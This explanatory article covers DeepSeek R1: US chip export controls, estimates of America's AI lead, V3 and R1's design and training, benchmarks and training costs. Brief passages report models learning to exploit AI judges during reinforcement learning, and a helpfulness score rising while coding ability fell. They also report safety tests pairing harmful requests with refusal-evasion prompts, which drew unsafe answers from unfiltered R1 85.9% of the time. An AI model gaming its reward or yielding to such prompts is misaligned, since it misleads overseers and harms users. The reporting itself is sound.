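# DeepSeek R1 and the argument over what it showed about the American lead in AI

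## The American lead and the chip controls before January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek R1, a large language model, which is an AI system that reads and writes text. Anyone could download R1, and it scored close to o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. The press reported that R1 cost under $6 million to train. A week after the release, shares of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell by about 17% in a day.

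After R1's release, people argued about the American lead in AI, meaning mainly the time it takes a Chinese model to match the ability of a US model. Since October 2022 the US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China through export controls, which forbid certain exports or require a licence for them. Critics saw R1 as evidence that the controls were failing or even backfiring. Supporters, including the head of the American AI company Anthropic, thought R1 was consistent with a US lead of several months and made tighter controls more important. Much of the dispute depends on facts from before R1 appeared, such as which chips DeepSeek could lawfully buy, and when.

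### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the largest, the model processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries to solve problems, and training shifts the weights toward answers that earn a reward, which can be as simple as a point for a correct sum.

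A reasoning model is one trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. This helps with hard problems in mathematics and programming, but it takes more computation per question, so chips matter for running the model (inference) as well as for training it.

A company can gain AI abilities that another company developed through open weights or distillation. Releasing open weights means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek did this with R1, while OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers and sold access. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only those outputs, so a company can distil from a model whose weights are private.

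All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation a developer can do with the chips and time available. Developers train frontier models, the most capable at a given date, on thousands of chips at once, and those chips must constantly exchange results. A chip's value for AI therefore depends on its processing power, the speed of its memory and the speed of its links to other chips. US officials based the export controls on these quantities.

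### The export controls, August 2022 to January 2025

The first restriction came before the general rules. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to send its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. These were Nvidia's best AI chips, dating from 2020 and 2022.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, restricted exports to China of advanced chips, items for supercomputers and tools for making advanced chips. It gave mostly military reasons. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), bureau officials said China used such technology to produce advanced weapons and speed up military decisions, and also to commit human rights abuses.

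Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out a broader aim in a speech. The United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) dropped that approach, saying that given how foundational some technologies were, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Commerce officials tied the new rules to this phrase at a public briefing on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

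Sullivan's examples in that sentence were advanced logic and memory chips. Elsewhere in the speech he named AI among the technologies in which leadership was a national security imperative, but he set no target for the gap between American and Chinese models. Later accounts often blur the distinction between a lead in chips and a lead in AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the phrase to "force multiplier technologies like AI". The distinction matters for judging R1 because a Chinese company can match an American model while China's chip industry remains far behind.

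The October 2022 rule was flawed because it restricted a chip only if it exceeded both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017, and thought that any new chip designed to stay below one threshold would take years to develop. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which draws on government and industry sources, they overlooked the spare circuits and tiny electrical fuses that Nvidia builds into its chips so that a factory defect need not ruin a whole one. By blowing fuses on A100s, Nvidia could slow their links without reducing their processing power, and it sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, took some minor re-engineering. DeepSeek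 later reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on H800s.

Sources differ on how much slower the links between chips became. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives 400 gigabytes a second for both chips, against a limit of 600, while CSIS's guide to the rules gives 300 for the H800. Either way, buyers lost little except speed in moving data between chips. Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood by December 2022 that the two chips were defeating the policy, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China that year, including some chips not widely used for AI.

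The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that the revision of 17 October 2023 dropped link speed as a test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its processing score reached 4,800, the old threshold, or if its score reached 1,600 and it also had enough performance per square millimetre. The lower threshold addressed the worry that buyers would gather weaker chips in large numbers, while the density test spared older products. Officials believed that chips built to fit the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and they now said openly that they wanted to deny China the means to train frontier models with military uses. The revision also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated,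 though they could still rent advanced chips from foreign cloud providers.

Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rule covered the A800 and H800, and that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong. The chip rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied to these chips immediately, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported.

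Nvidia answered with the H20, which it announced in November 2023. The chip was an H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them. According to Nvidia (2025), the company could sell the H20 to China without a licence until 9 April 2025, so it was legal to buy when R1 came out.

| Chip | What Nvidia had reduced | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
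|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nothing | Until 26 August 2022 |
| A800 | Speed of links between chips | From its launch after the October 2022 rule until 23 October 2023 |
| H100 | Nothing | Never |
| H800 | Speed of links between chips | From its launch after the October 2022 rule until 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | Number of processing cores | From its launch after the October 2023 rule until 9 April 2025 |

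In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to the whole of China, a measure that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* puts first among that month's changes. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor. It can deliver data more than a hundred times faster than ordinary memory, and without it a fast AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered the oldest grade covered by the ban, and the leading AI processors of Huawei, China's main designer of such chips, relied on memory from South Korea's Samsung. The ban therefore mainly affected China's ability to make its own AI chips. The same package tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which exporters may not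 sell listed goods without a licence. It did not restrict Nvidia's H20, although that chip contains high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in early 2025 before the government began requiring a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) presented the last of the Biden administration's rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, on 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release. The framework extended licensing to most of the world to stop China obtaining American computing power through third countries. Eighteen partner countries could buy freely, most others faced caps on the total computing power they could import, and applications for China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with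 more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted open-weight models. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the framework's purpose as preserving the American lead in AI, a broader goal than the lead in chips that Sullivan described. Companies had a year to comply, so the framework did not affect how DeepSeek made R1.

### DeepSeek before R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade by algorithm. Liang was an engineer who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, and the fund was among the largest of its kind in China. Trading firms like this often run their own data centres and work obsessively to make them faster, since a small gain in speed can decide whether a trade makes money. CSIS sees that habit as one source of DeepSeek's later skill at getting more out of each chip.

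Liang said High-Flyer had about 100 AI chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that he began buying Nvidia processors by the thousand in 2021, and that acquaintances thought it was a quirky hobby. By mid-2022 the fund owned more than 10,000 A100s and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many A100s. No export control restricted these purchases, because the first licence requirement came later, in August 2022. In an interview quoted in a second Fortune (2025) article, Liang compared the spending to buying a piano, which one does because one can afford to and because there are people eager to play.

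In 2023 he set up DeepSeek as a separate company. He explained in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that its large models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer paid for everything. DeepSeek's stated goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and it put research ahead of products.

Specialists noticed DeepSeek well before the public did. In May 2024 it released V2, an open model with a new internal design that made it very cheap to run. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a seventh of the cost of a comparable open model from Meta and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies cut their own prices in response. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, records the reaction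 abroad. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese models would become as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars.

Liang said that V2 was an ordinary innovation by American standards and that it surprised people in Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had made it. He also said that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

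### Estimates of the lead

Opinion on the size of the American lead shifted considerably in the year before R1. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Bloomberg that the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which in his world was "an eternity" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* had reported the estimate by May 2024. That July, Liang said people in China usually put the gap at one or two years, though he thought the deeper gap was between originality and imitation.

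By November Schmidt had changed his mind. He told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. In another Bloomberg interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong to think China was more than two years behind, because new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, had caught up or come very close. Schmidt was well connected, yet his estimate shifted by two years or more within months, which suggests that people were measuring the lead loosely.

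The US government's estimate of the lead fell between Schmidt's two. On the day the AI Diffusion Framework was announced, a senior official told reporters that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead and that "every minute counts", according to Axios (2025), which cited no test or benchmark for the range. The official was defending new controls and had reason to present the lead as real but fragile. Four days later, and three days before R1's release, Axios (2025) wrote that Chinese developers were performing just short of the best American models with far less money and far fewer chips. It suggested that the controls might have preserved a short American lead but also pushed Chinese companies toward efficiency, and these two points became the two sides of the later argument.

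These estimates measure the lead in time, meaning how long it takes a Chinese model to match an American one. Some people instead use "lead" to mean the difference in how much compute each country has, which is the only kind of lead that chip controls affect directly. Others mean the difference in how much money or compute each side needs to reach a given capability. These three leads can change independently. For example, a company with a tenth of its rival's chips may match the rival's model within months if its methods are good, then fall behind again once the rival applies similar methods to its larger stock of chips.

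In his interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought weaker model design and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and poorer use of data doubled it again.

Costs fall over time for every developer, however. The research institute Epoch AI estimates, in figures that CSIS cites, that better algorithms and designs roughly triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year. At that rate, a developer who reaches a given level of ability a year after the leader should need about a third of the leader's compute, and one who reaches it two years after should need about a ninth. A cheap Chinese model is evidence of a cost advantage only if it cost less than this trend predicts. By this estimate, Liang's fourfold handicap was equivalent to about fifteen months of progress,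 which is within the one or two years he mentioned.

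## How DeepSeek built V3 and R1, and how well they performed

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a model it had released in December 2024. Most of the engineering that helped DeepSeek get more out of restricted chips went into V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800 chips.

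The chips sat in servers of eight. Within a server they exchanged data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection, and the servers exchanged data over a slower network, InfiniBand. NVLink was slower on the H800 than on the unrestricted version of the chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the speeds as 400 and 900 gigabytes a second. To make up some of the loss, DeepSeek gave every chip its own InfiniBand card.

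### V3's design

The largest reduction in calculation came from a design called mixture of experts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and V3 has 61. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter in a layer helps to process every token. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced the largest block of parameters with 257 smaller blocks, called experts. One expert processes all tokens. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits a token, sends the token to the eight best, and adds up their outputs, giving higher-scoring experts more weight. Zhao and colleagues put training V3 at about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

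A mixture-of-experts model trains badly if a few experts attract most of the tokens, because the chips that hold them become overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance, which reduces accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek relied mostly on a bias added to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. The bias affected which experts the layer picked but not how much weight their outputs received.

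V3's second saving was in memory. As a model writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and it stores numbers about them in the chip's memory to avoid repeating work. This store, the attention cache, grows with the text, and reading it can take longer than the calculation. A conventional design of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress these into 576 and reconstruct what it needs from them. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, while the large Llama model needs 516. The difference matters for reasoning models because they write long chains of thought. A 9,000-token chain takes about 0.6 gigabytes in V3's design and 4.6 in Llama's.

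DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed of the main calculations and halves the memory they need. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so a single unusually large number can force the rest onto a scale where small differences disappear. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, with 128 numbers to a group for the data passing through the model. It also found that the H800 rounded too heavily when adding long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training.

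The remaining problem was communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's data had to travel to its experts and back at almost every layer. Without a fix, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, has each chip work on two small batches of text. One moves forward through the layers to produce a prediction, while the other moves backward to work out how the weights should change. While one batch's data is in transit, the chip calculates for the other. The engineers reported that nearly all of the communication took place during calculation.

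Only some of these techniques helped with the H800's slow links. Mixture of experts made the problem worse, because it cut calculation but added traffic. The compressed cache saved memory but did little for links between chips. The 8-bit format helped somewhat by halving the data sent to the experts, although their results came back in 16 bits. DualPipe helped most with waiting time, whichever link caused it. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. This eased the load on InfiniBand, because a token could cross the network once per server and then reach several experts over NVLink.

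The most direct response by Zhao and colleagues to the slower NVLink was to avoid splitting each layer's calculations among a server's chips during training. This common technique requires constant exchanges over NVLink, which made it inefficient on the H800. DeepSeek could do without it only after reducing the memory that training needed. Up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units were still busy moving data.

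The engineers had designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". By their account, the controls limited the size of the cluster, while the slower links mainly made more engineering work for them.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, often written by people. The second is reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the first step when they trained R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1*. They suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave their checking and false starts out of written answers. They started from V3-Base, the version of V3 produced by pretraining.

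The method needs questions whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The team excluded proofs because they are hard to mark automatically. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning and the final answer in the right places. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. The team did not use another AI model as a judge because it had seen models learn to exploit a judge's flaws during long training runs.

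For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 answers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in 2024, compares each answer with the rest of its group. It gives answer *i*, whose reward is rᵢ, a number called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

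If only the first of four answers is correct and all four have the right format, the format reward cancels out and the remaining rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only about 0.58, and the wrong one about −1.73. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method works only if the starting model can already solve some of the problems at least occasionally.

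To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much a single update can change the probability of any token and applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The team replaced that copy with the model's latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

GRPO's main advantage is that it takes less computation than PPO, the standard algorithm. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the language model itself, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn. This is hard with a long chain of thought, because the language model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it needs no second model. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems with a small model, PPO did much worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

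DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

The answers also grew longer, reaching thousands of tokens, although training did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The team used the phrase "aha moment" to describe one passage in which an intermediate version interrupted itself to re-examine its algebra.

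R1-Zero developed these habits from what V3-Base had learned in pretraining. Guo and colleagues noted that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, which allowed V3-Base to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. (Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers by OpenAI's models, which became the subject of a separate dispute.) Reinforcement learning made the model check and backtrack far more often and at greater length.

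### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it followed instructions badly. DeepSeek trained R1, the version for users, in four stages.

In the first stage, the team trained V3-Base on a few thousand starter examples. To make them, it collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero and had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a conversational style. As a result, R1 tends to write "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero more often used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek chose this style mainly for commercial reasons, because users found it more engaging. Guo and colleagues warned that the style could also make people trust the model more than they should, and said that its vividness mostly reflected DeepSeek's design choices.

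The second stage used the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language. That reward made the results slightly worse, but the team kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

In the third stage, the team used the partly trained model to generate many solutions and kept the correct ones, about 600,000. The team added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, many of them from V3's training data. It then trained V3-Base again on the combined set.

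A final round of reinforcement learning mixed problems that had checkable answers with general requests. A program can't mark a response such as an essay, so for the general requests the team did use AI judges, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The team added these requests only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs, the score from the helpfulness judge kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

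| Stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after starter examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After training on selected answers | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The four stages made R1 much more useful than R1-Zero, but raised its score on this mathematics test by less than two points. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero scored 75.8%. On China's national high-school mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%.

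### R1 beside o1 in early 2025

DeepSeek said R1 performed on par with o1. The comparison in Guo and colleagues' paper broadly supports this claim for mathematics and competitive programming, but supports it less well in other areas.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
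| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

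DeepSeek ran the tests on its own models but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The test conditions may therefore have differed somewhat, so small gaps mean little. R1's advantage on AIME is a fraction of one problem. The gaps on science, code editing and especially factual recall are too large to dismiss.

A model can also do well on a published test because it saw the questions in training. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with test questions, about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 might be contaminated. AIME 2025 was a fairer check because it took place after R1's release. Guo and colleagues reported that R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15, slightly below o1's 12.0.

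Outside evaluations in early 2025 also put R1 and o1 close together. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two unnamed models' answers, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, in a ranking adjusted for length and formatting. These votes measure which answers people prefer, not whether they are correct. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles published that March, barely separated the models. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported 0.3% for both R1 and R1-Zero, an estimated 1% for o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, and zero for OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.5.

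Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote shortly after R1's release that V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks, but that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "remains much better" at others, such as real-world coding. As a competitor, he had an interest in saying so, and DeepSeek's own results only partly support his claim. Claude scored 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of V3, R1 and o1, but 45.3% on Aider-Polyglot, below both DeepSeek models.

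DeepSeek admitted that R1 was weak at software engineering. Tests for real software projects take a long time to run, which slows reinforcement learning, so the team had done little of it in this area and R1 improved only modestly on V3. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it was weaker than other models at producing output in a fixed structure. It sometimes reasoned at length about simple questions, and it might reason or reply in English when a user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese. Showing it a few worked examples in the prompt, which helps many models, consistently made its results worse.

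Safety was another weak point, and it mattered more because anyone could download the model. Guo and colleagues combined harmful requests with prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Without a filter, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 12.1% for o1. The filter DeepSeek ran on its own service cut R1's rate to 4.3%, but people who ran R1 on their own machines had no such filter unless they built one.

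### The terms of release

DeepSeek (2025) published the weights of R1 and R1-Zero under the MIT License, a standard and very permissive software licence. Earlier DeepSeek models had used the company's own licence. According to the press release translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the company found that developers had to do extra work to understand non-standard terms. Under the new licence, developers could use the models commercially without applying for permission. DeepSeek also changed its user agreement to explicitly allow customers to train other models on R1's outputs.

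Developers who preferred not to run such a large model themselves could pay to use it on DeepSeek's servers, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *o1* page lists $15 and $60, and *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) gave the same prices that March. o1 therefore cost about 27 times as much as R1 for both input and output. Prices include whatever profit or loss the seller chooses, so this ratio does not measure how much more efficiently R1 ran.

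R1 also showed its chain of thought to users, while OpenAI kept o1's hidden. Amodei suspected this was one of the main reasons R1 drew so much attention. In a footnote quoted by Willison, he called it "a user interface choice", unrelated to the model itself. The choice also let other developers collect R1's full reasoning and train their own models on it.

DeepSeek itself trained six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on them. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, above the 63.6% of o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. Even the smallest scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score, although it did much worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science.

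The team also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without learning from a stronger one. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Distillation took less computing power and gave better results for a small model, but it required someone to build the large model first.

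### Whether V3 or R1-Zero was the real advance

Amodei thought the public had reacted to the wrong release. He wrote that V3 "was actually the real innovation" and that R1 was much less interesting as engineering. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) that "R1-Zero is more important than R1". A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compared the two views and asked whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the large American laboratories or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down.

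DeepSeek's own failures are good evidence for Amodei's side. The team first tried reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME problems. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The method worked once the team moved to larger models, and it worked far better on V3-Base than on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. V3 also took most of the computing. Its pretraining used 2,048 chips for nearly two months, while R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 512 for about eight days.

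V3-Base solved few AIME problems before reinforcement learning turned it into R1-Zero, which solved most of them. The released version of V3 doesn't cleanly show what pretraining alone can do, because DeepSeek had trained it partly on reasoning from an early model in the R1 series. Even with that help, it scored only half as much as R1-Zero on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on a Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 was released, so that the model could not have learned its reasoning from o1's outputs. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. This suggests that a small model can also benefit if its pretraining included enough mathematics.

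OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train o1, so at least one American laboratory already knew the general approach, and Amodei had reason to find V3's efficiency more impressive. But OpenAI had kept its method secret. With R1-Zero, DeepSeek published a working method that was simple enough for any developer with a strong pretrained model, American or Chinese, to try.

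## What R1 cost to train

V3 took nearly all of the money as well as most of the computing. The figure of just under $6 million that made DeepSeek famous was the cost of V3. DeepSeek published it in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and gave no cost for R1 in January. Many journalists reported it as the cost of R1. In the Fortune article *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, McKenna (2025) wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. The two months and the $6 million were both for V3.

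### The two figures DeepSeek published

DeepSeek calculated its training costs from GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip working for one hour. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion tokens of V3's pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. The full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 GPU-hours extending the length of text V3 could handle and 5,000 turning it into an assistant. It multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

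DeepSeek never paid a bill for this amount. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that the company did not rent the servers and that this was not its only training run. The estimate also depends on the assumed rental price. The same run would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour and $8.4 million at $3, so GPU-hours are the safer unit for comparing models.

The hours cover one successful run. DeepSeek said it never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3 and repeat part of the training. It also said the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one feature of a model to see how much it contributes.

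DeepSeek disclosed R1's own training cost eight months after releasing the model, in the supplementary material to a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
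|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The cost of training R1-Zero should count toward the total because DeepSeek made R1's starter examples from R1-Zero's solutions. The cost of training V3 as an assistant arguably should be left out, since R1 began from V3-Base, but that would lower the total by only $10,000.

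"Under $6 million for R1" was, then, nearly right as a final-run cost, though partly by luck. Journalists applied V3's figure to R1 before DeepSeek had disclosed the cost of the extra training, which turned out to add only about 5%.

In September some coverage made the opposite mistake. A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, much less than the figures reported for American rivals. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from Nature, put $300,000 in its subheading but explained in the text that the base model, V3, had cost roughly $6 million more. The $300,000 covers only turning V3 into R1. Another developer could download V3 for free and pay only for that step, but DeepSeek paid for both.

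### Checking the arithmetic

Some people did not believe DeepSeek's account. Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment firm Baird, told McKenna he doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s and that he put little trust in what Chinese companies said. The cost claim can be checked against the speed of the chips.

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how the weights should change. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count, and V3 has 37 billion of these:

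6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining come to about 9.6 billion seconds of work by a single chip. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives each chip's average speed:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 340 trillion operations a second

The H800's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which V3 used for most of its arithmetic. For DeepSeek's figures to be right, the chips must have averaged 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Chips never sustain their peak in training, because they spend time waiting for data, but these percentages are not suspiciously high.

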